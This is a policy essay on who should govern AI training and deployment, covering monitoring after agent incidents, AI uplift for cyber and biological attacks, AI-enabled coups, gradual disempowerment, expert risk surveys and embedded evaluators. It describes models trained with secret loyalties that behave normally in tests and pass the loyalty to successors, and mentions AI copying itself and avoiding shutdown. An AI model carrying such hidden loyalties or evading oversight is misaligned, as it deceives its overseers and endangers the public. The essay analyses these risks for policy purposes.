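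Suppose a rule on training and internal use cost the industry $1 billion a year and halved the danger. If the only danger were 20 accidents a year at $10 million each, the rule would save $100 million a year, less than it costs. If there were also a 0.1% yearly chance of $10 trillion in damage, the rule would save another $5 billion a year on average. With these invented figures, the rule pays for itself once the yearly chance of the larger disaster is about 1 in 5,000. A sceptic who finds the argument unconvincing could still support such a rule if they think the chance is higher than that.

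| Who decides | If irreversible catastrophe is possible | If accidents are always recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Must stop dangerous runs, but should not have the last word on restarting them | Can decide, if they report incidents and pay for harm |
| Users, markets and courts | Act too late | Provide the main check |
| A regulator | Needs powers over training and internal use | Sets reporting and containment rules |
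| The national security executive | Protects model weights and responds to emergencies | Helps with ordinary cyber defence |
| The public | Sets the acceptable risk in advance | Acts through ordinary legislation |
| An international body or ban | Has its strongest case | Mainly helps countries share information |

Amodei's botnet falls between the two columns. The world could probably recover from hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the company responsible might not be able to pay for it. Compulsory insurance and limits on testing would make sense for a danger of that size, while a permanent ban on superintelligence would be harder to justify.

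### Authority over training and internal use

Regulators can't supervise every action of tens of thousands of agents, but they could require developers to monitor training and internal use, and they could decide when a developer may resume after a serious incident. OpenAI has already adopted part of this. It monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI can change these rules, but a law could make similar ones binding on every frontier developer.

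The power to approve a restart matters because of what happened in early July. OpenAI had stopped some of its tests and could have asked whether the agents' earlier messages pointed to a larger problem, but it repaired the security fault and resumed testing. An outside body might have approved the restart too, because the people in charge of the response did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. To do better, that body would need direct access to monitoring records and to the staff who had reported anything strange.

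Outsiders would also need to look further back than they could in August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address that cause. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could publish the basic facts sooner. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader proposed a law requiring companies to submit to serious investigations, with the kind of access American crash investigators get. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts for the last visit, but it could have refused.

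Developers reasonably object that giving more people access to a model creates more chances for someone to steal it, and that a long wait for approval could delay research that makes models safer. A restart rule should therefore apply only after serious incidents and let developers continue low-risk work on an isolated system. Inspectors can also work on the company's premises, as the METR team did, so no weights have to leave the building.

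Someone who accepts only the weak version of the argument can still support monitoring and incident reports, because courts and insurers need to know what happened. Requiring approval before a restart is harder to justify on that view, since a developer that will pay for the next accident already has a reason to prevent it.

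## If the danger is misuse, seized power or gradual loss of influence

An AI system can contribute to a catastrophe even if it does exactly what people ask. A terrorist might use it to make a virus, or a president might use it to seize power without soldiers' cooperation. Millions of businesses might each use it sensibly and together leave most people with little influence over their society.

Who should decide depends on which of these dangers we want to prevent. The risk of misuse is a reason to let fewer people use the best models, but the risk of a coup is a reason to spread access and authority more widely. Restricting a model does little about a gradual loss of influence, because no particular model causes it.

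### What AI adds to a cyberattack

Of the three dangers, catastrophic misuse has the best evidence, and most of it concerns hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for them to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also solved a second range.

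Those two networks were small and undefended, so AISI spent five months building a harder one with the American security company SpecterOps. The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its builders did not plant a way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI expected no public model to solve the range in 2026.

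Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened cyber range the first time AISI used it. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
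| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI states in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and an error in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems directly, though without passwords. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI nevertheless calls its results a floor, and better tools or human help might well improve them. That seems a fair description of the models' skill, but a company with a good security team would be harder to attack than Zero Energy was.

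Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, draws a similar distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, but many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thinks the newest models can perhaps already break into some British organisations on their own.

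In the real attacks the NCSC had seen, AI had not made any new kind of attack possible, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary of the agency's annual review by the trade association techUK. Most successful attackers still exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software. However, the review came out a month before the Zero Energy results, and familiar attacks could still do enormous damage if thousands of people could each launch one for $168.

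### What AI adds to a biological attack

A biological attack could kill far more people, but there is less evidence that AI would help someone carry one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

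The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, and the difference was not significant. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though chance could also explain that gap. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

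So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge benefit from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

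A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), changed the explanation for the result by finding that the AI models had often given bad advice. The original coding had suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill, because 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right DNA fragments but only 12 went on to assemble them correctly. The later analysis checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did so, instead of 21%. It also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

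This is a good reason not to use the 2025 result as evidence that current models are safe. The trial doesn't show how much current models would help, and no comparable laboratory trial of them seems to be public. Participants had a stocked laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find the materials and equipment. Even so, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

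Experts may be a more immediate danger than novices. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI can amplify existing expertise. The article describes five cases that Anthropic reported in September, in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some of the requests apparently came from state laboratories, according to *New York Times*, a Greek summary of the newspaper's reporting on enikos.gr. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests don't prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

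### When fewer hands make people safer

If a model could help its users cause mass harm, every extra user adds a little to the risk. A government can reduce the number of users by requiring developers to check who their customers are and by banning the release of some models' weights.

Governments can also test models in secret. Attackers could learn what to ask from a published test that showed exactly where a model helps with a biological weapon. Officials who have studied past weapons programmes know which steps are hardest, and they can't share all of that knowledge with a company.

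Britain is building an AI Biosecurity Lab that might do some of this work. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab is meant to speed up medical research and ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. It will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies might therefore supply two-thirds of the resources of a lab that studies the dangers of their own products, so it is important that the government choose the tests and decide what happens after a bad result.

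Restricting access can also do harm, because it keeps out people who would use the model for defence. Let $A$ be the damage that attackers would do each month with unrestricted access, $r$ the share of this damage that the restriction prevents, and $D$ the damage that excluded defenders could have prevented with the model. The restriction makes people safer if

$$r \times A > D$$

Suppose attackers would use a model to do $100 million of damage a month, and restricting access would shut out defenders who could have prevented $50 million. A restriction that stops 80% of the attackers' damage saves $30 million a month overall. If it stops only 40% because attackers can switch to a similar model elsewhere, it costs $10 million a month. These gains or losses last until everyone has such a model, so a short head start makes a good restriction less valuable but not harmful.

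In cybersecurity, $D$ is large because attackers and defenders need the same help. The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable in June consisted mainly of asking it to find and fix flaws in code. The British government uses frontier AI to find flaws too, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that a pilot found hundreds of possible ones in government software. A short list of approved users would probably favour banks and large technology companies. Small organisations with old computers would have to wait for access, although the NCSC expects them to become more attractive targets.

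Keeping $r$ high is also hard. A month after Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who cited this similarity to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The similarity weakens the case for restricting one company's model more than it weakens the case for worrying about both.

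Open weights will make restrictions even harder. Haigh expects the hacking ability AISI measured to reach open-weight models during 2027, according to Diario TI. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, attackers would then have this ability in roughly the form AISI tested. A government could forbid its own companies to publish weights, but people could still download a foreign model.

In biology, $D$ is smaller. Few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, and a developer can check the credentials of those who do. Defence is also slower, because a company can repair software within hours but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. The case for restricting access is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking, even though there is better evidence that AI helps hackers.

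A law that restricts only the largest models, using a computing threshold like the FRONTIER Act's, would miss some specialised biology models because they are small. One biology model trained on genetic data can design new viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times reports that RAND, an American research organisation, recommends several layers of protection, including checks on people who order the necessary materials.

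The risk of misuse is therefore a reason for state control only where the state can keep attackers from getting access to the model and defenders can manage without it. The state also has to be trustworthy. If government laboratories are among those trying to misuse AI, letting each government control access in its own country won't stop them.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the protection such refusals give, even in an established democracy.

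The most direct route to seizing power is to replace people with AI systems that openly obey one leader. A president could give military robots orders that soldiers would refuse, and have AI systems do the work of officials who would resign or talk to journalists. If the law already allowed him to command the systems, he wouldn't need to hide anything from their builders.

A second route is a secret loyalty. Someone who controls a model's training could teach it to serve them while behaving normally in tests. The army might then buy the model without knowing about the loyalty and put it in weapons or command systems. If the developer also used the model to build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them, so a single act of sabotage might affect every later version.

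The third danger is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might have the only models that are far better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking. They could use those models to gain an advantage before anyone else knew what the models could do. Restricting access to a powerful enough model creates this danger, and secrecy makes it worse.

A single national AI project would be especially dangerous because it would combine all three routes. It would have the best models, supply them to the army, and answer to the president who commands it. Courts depend on people to carry out their rulings, so if AI systems that obey only the president replace those people, a ruling may have no effect. This weakens Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a government project would be safer than private control because officials answer to courts and a chain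 of command.

Private companies could also be the threat. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He points out that they control data centres and frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. A month later, Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026) reported that Amodei was uneasy about how much power the industry had gained, almost overnight and by accident. His warning is some evidence against leaving decisions to developers, since it goes against his own interest, though he has continued to build the models.

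The main objection is that no such coup has happened and current AI could not carry one out. Armies still need people to fly aircraft, repair vehicles and guard buildings. There is also much less evidence for this risk than for cyberattacks, where AISI can test a model directly. Defenders of the argument can reply that a leader doesn't need to replace everyone. If a coup once needed the help of 10,000 people and AI reduced that to 500, the leader could choose only the most loyal. The leader would also have to trust the AI systems, so an attempted coup could lead to a loss of control.

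### Dividing the decision rights

People who fear a coup should want no single person or body to hold all the rights over a powerful model. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers set rules against using AI to seize power, have outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

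The six decision rights suggest how this could work. A developer could keep the right to start a project, but at least two people who don't report to each other should have to approve any change to the training of a model meant for the army. Some inspectors should be people whom neither the developer nor the president appoints, such as congressional committee staff with security clearances. Congress could set the conditions of use, including a rule that military AI must refuse plainly illegal orders, no matter who gives them.

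The right to refuse a deployment should then belong to a regulator whose head the president can't dismiss at will. The executive could be allowed to withdraw a model in an emergency, provided a judge reviews the order within days. Courts would hear claims for compensation, but those claims matter least here because a successful coup leader would probably control the courts too.

Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans was a check of this kind. But a company that could switch off an army's software at will would also be a danger. A safer arrangement would let the company refuse to build a system but give someone else control of it once the army has installed it.

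Giving more groups access to a model increases the risk of misuse, because it could be stolen from any of them. Suppose each group has a 1% chance per year of having the model stolen, and that if one group tries to seize power, each of the others has a 50% chance of stopping it.

| Groups with full access | Chance a year that attackers get the model | Chance that nobody stops an attempted coup |
|---|---|---|
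| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 25% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | Less than 0.001% |

With these invented figures, going from one group to five gives most of the protection against a coup. Going from five to twenty adds little protection and makes theft nearly four times as likely. Someone who worries about both dangers can therefore favour a handful of vetted groups over either a monopoly or open weights.

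The table assumes the groups act independently. Five companies that all depend on the same president for export licences and government contracts might give little more protection than one. At least some of the groups should therefore answer to Congress, the states or allied countries.

### A loss of influence with no release to veto

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a slow loss of human influence could become permanent even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system. Companies would replace workers to save money, and governments would automate offices to save time. People might come to prefer AI-written books and AI friends.

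Each change would make the others easier. A company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few automated companies has less reason to listen to people who pay little tax. If people also get their news and advice from AI, they may find it harder to notice these changes or organise against them.

A regulator that examines one release at a time can't do much about this. Suppose companies release 1,000 AI products, and each reduces workers' share of national income by a thousandth of its current level. A regulator that refuses any product with ten times that effect would approve them all. If workers started with 60% of national income, they would end with

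$$60\% \times 0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 22\%$$

If people lost influence gradually, no single product would be responsible for more than a tiny part of the loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats a gradual loss of control as caused by many actors, with no single defining event. It places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

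Those decisions belong mostly to legislatures, since only they can change tax, employment, property and election law. They could tax the profits from automation and pay everyone a share. They could also forbid AI systems to own property, or require that a human make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison.

Money alone may not preserve people's influence. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but doesn't guarantee the dividend. If people depended on such payments for most of their income and had no work to withhold, they would have little power to resist a cut.

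The reason for constitutional rules is that an ordinary law protects people only while legislators care about them, and if this argument is right, legislators will come to care less. A constitution could guarantee each citizen a share of the income from AI and reserve elected office, judgeships and military command for humans. People would have to pass the amendment early, while they still had enough influence to do so. National rules might also need international support, because a country that limits automation could lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues call for both international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

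### Doubts about gradual disempowerment

Critics question whether the process would continue to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But people who see their influence shrinking might interrupt that advance, much as American voters restricted data centres in November.

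People also may not need to be economically useful to have political influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway's government earns a lot of money from oil and still answers to its citizens. If votes are enough to preserve people's influence, automation could make them richer without making them powerless.

Supporters can reply that the workers around pensioners are their children and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet had a whole population whose work nobody needed. Norway is a special case because it had a strong parliament and independent courts before it found oil, so its example supports acting early more than doing nothing.

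The disagreement is partly about speed. If people lose influence over 50 years, they will have many elections to respond, but a change over five years could happen too fast for a legislature that needs three years to pass a law. Supporters should become less worried if AI does much more of the work while wages, tax revenue from workers and politicians' responsiveness to voters hold steady. Critics should become more worried if all three fall together and new laws don't reverse the decline.

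### Remedies that work against each other

Someone who accepts several of these arguments can't simply combine the remedies, because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. A short list of approved users makes misuse harder but gives the people on the list, and whoever writes it, an advantage over everyone else. Secret tests keep dangerous knowledge from attackers but also make it easier for officials to hide abuse. Open weights prevent a monopoly but also help terrorists and thieves.

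The remedies for gradual disempowerment conflict less with those for misuse and seized power, because taxes and voting rights don't determine who can use a model. But a government that owned the only AI company could easily share the company's income with everyone, and would also have the means to stop holding elections.

In the table, an asterisk marks a remedy that makes another danger worse, and the last column names the conflict.

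| Who decides | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse | Seized power | Gradual loss of influence | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Can stop a dangerous run fastest | Can screen customers* | May be the threat | Gain from replacing workers | Screening lets a company choose who gets the most powerful models |
| Users, markets and courts | Act too late | Act too late for a pandemic, but help against ordinary hacking | Wide access prevents a monopoly* | Drive the process | Wide access also helps attackers |
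| A regulator | Needs powers over training and internal use | Can refuse open weights* | Helps if independent of the executive | Sees only one release at a time | A ban on open weights leaves fewer groups with powerful models |
| The national security executive | Can respond to emergencies | Has its strongest case, if it can limit access* | May be the threat | Has few useful tools | Control over access can give the executive exclusive access |
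| The public | Can set the acceptable risk | Can set the acceptable risk, but can't see secret evidence | Can demand openness and divided powers* | Has its strongest case, through legislatures | Openness can reveal dangerous knowledge |
| An international body or ban | Has its strongest case | Can limit open weights in every member state | Inspectors help, but a world monopoly* is a threat | Can discourage countries from undercutting one another | A monopoly that prevents misuse and unsafe races would have no rival to check it |

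## Who judges the risk when experts disagree

If who should decide on AI deployment depends on which dangers are real, someone has to judge the dangers first. That person or body would already hold much of the power, because a judge who thought loss of control over AI unlikely would leave most decisions to developers, markets and courts, while one who thought it likely would give them to a regulator or an international body.

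Everyone who might judge the risk has a stake in the answer. Developers sell the product they would be judging. A regulator gets more staff and money if the danger is real, and security officials get more control. Researchers who have spent years warning about AI, or dismissing the warnings, would find it embarrassing to change sides. Appointing a neutral panel raises the same problem, because somebody with a stake would have to choose its members.

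Courts face a similar regress and stop it by settling the procedure before anyone knows the verdict. Both sides in a trial can object to a biased juror, but neither can pick a new jury after losing. Whether this could work for AI depends on how much the experts disagree and why.

### How far apart the experts are

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey, questioning 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, and published the results in a journal in 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper on a Harvard audience, reports that 1,321 of them answered a general question about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers.

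The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares experts with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts, argued in teams and could revise their answers. In 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an eight-week debate.

| Who answered | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
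| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in the FRI tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the FRI tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 worried participants in the FRI debate, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI by 2100 | 25% before, 20% after |
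| 11 sceptics in the FRI debate, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI by 2100 | 0.10% before, 0.12% after |

After eight weeks, the worried group's median risk estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. The two sides also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The best candidate was an independent finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about a twentieth of the gap. For the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%, so they disagreed largely about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

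We can't use past accuracy to decide whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. It happened in 2025, so both groups underestimated AI. When FRI checked the short-term forecasts, the more accurate people were not clearly more or less worried about extinction.

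Experts also disagree about less extreme events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 FRI panel on whether AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. Those forecasts can be checked in 2040, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the result.

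Small changes in a question can also change the answers. In an earlier survey that Grace (2022) describes, the median researcher put the chance of extinction from humans failing to control AI at 10%, but the chance of extinction from AI of any kind at 5%. The first is one form of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the inconsistency.

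The choice of respondents matters even more. The Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the event, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend an event on extinction. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He knows the technology far better than most people in the surveys, but he also chose a career in preventing this danger. Asking AI models doesn't solve this problem either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the AI Impacts question, but all of them learned from human writing and were trained by companies with a stake in the answer.

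### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence can settle disagreements about how dangerous AI is, but not about how much danger is acceptable, because that is a question of value. The surveys mix the two kinds of question, because people have to decide what counts as "severe disempowerment" before they can estimate its probability. Two people might both expect AI to run the economy while humans live comfortably on the proceeds, but only one of them might consider that a catastrophe.

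"Catastrophe" can also mean something much milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. A sceptic about extinction could agree with all of these estimates. The same experts gave developers and public authorities the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, which suggests that people can agree on who should act even when they disagree about how bad the outcomes could be.

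### How sure someone needs to be

A person choosing a decider needs only to know whether the danger is above or below some threshold. Suppose that releasing models unchecked will cost society 1,000 units if a particular risk argument is true and nothing if it is false. Prior approval would halve the loss but always costs 20 units in delay and paperwork. If $p$ is the probability that the argument is true, approval is worthwhile when

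$$500p + 20 < 1{,}000p$$

which means when $p$ is above 4%. Now suppose that the power to refuse releases also brings a 5% chance of state abuse costing 400 units. That adds 20 units to the expected cost, and the threshold rises to 8%.

The median AI researcher's 5% lies between these two thresholds. Someone who applied that number to this example would support prior approval if they trusted the government and oppose it if they feared abuse. The result depends just as much on how well approval works:

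| Share of the loss that approval prevents | Threshold with no risk of abuse | Threshold with the risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4% | 8% |
| A quarter | 8% | 16% |
| A tenth | 20% | 40% |

Even someone who thinks the danger quite likely can therefore reasonably oppose a regulator they expect to be incompetent. Less burdensome measures need much less agreement. If a duty to report incidents imposed a burden of 0.1 units and prevented a tenth of the loss, it would be worthwhile if the chance of the loss were above 0.1%, and even the median sceptic in the FRI debate would just about support it.

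The example treats the argument as either true or false, though the danger could be partly real. It assumes that no foreign developer releases a similar model and that a company left unchecked never abuses its own power. It adds together losses that fall on different people and treats an irreversible loss like any other. Somebody also has to estimate the 5% chance of abuse, and officials are poorly placed to do that. The two risks may also be connected, since a frightened public might give the state powers that are easier to abuse.

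### The physicists who checked their own bomb

The physicists planning the atomic bomb judged for themselves whether it might kill everyone. When they met in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe did the calculations and soon concluded that this wouldn't happen.

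J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, had taken the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been above about three in a million. Bethe maintained that ignition was impossible. If Buck's account is right, Compton alone chose an acceptable risk for the whole world, without the public's knowledge.

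The physicists were right, and they deserve credit for taking the question seriously. But they believed they were in a race with Germany, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work. The best-known written version of the calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. Its authors also found ignition highly unlikely, but still wanted more research because the argument was complex and the experimental basis weak.

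Eight years later, American weapons scientists seriously underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. They expected about 6 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the number a calculation produces. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about

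$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

or ten in a million. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure and more than three times Compton's limit. Outside checking is valuable because it can reduce the 1%.

Bethe could calculate how fast a hot gas loses energy, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained model will do. A small group of AI developers can still be right about the risks, but outsiders have less reason to trust their judgment than they had to trust the physicists'.

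### Government institutes and paid auditors

One way to limit the problem is to let one body judge the risk and another decide what to do about it. Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, are not funded by developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits their tests with concrete improvements to the company's systems. But neither can require a company to hand over a model, and both answer to governments that also want a successful AI industry.

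Paid auditors have a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, but it would still have a reason to avoid offending a partner.

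OpenAI has also offered to pay its outside testers. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it promised that payment would never depend on the results, but it kept the right to approve what testers published. The promise removes the most direct incentive to go easy on the company, though testers who want to be hired again still have a reason to do so.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a better way to choose and pay evaluators. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar pool and let someone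 else assign the evaluators. But a judgement about a model is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, and very few organisations are qualified to assess frontier models.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests can also be short. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to test the abilities of Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's September releases, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

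Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had started work with company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the terms for Apollo. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

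| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, and statements by employees that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't prove | Non-public information and all results about internal-only models |

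All three assessors can tell the public if restrictions affected their work. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

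Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the firings may make other staff hesitate to tell evaluators anything awkward.

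METR's record at Anthropic shows that an evaluator with good access can still disagree with the company. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data and staff interviews from before and during the embedding. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but a poor one to withhold them from a regulator who could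 protect secrets.

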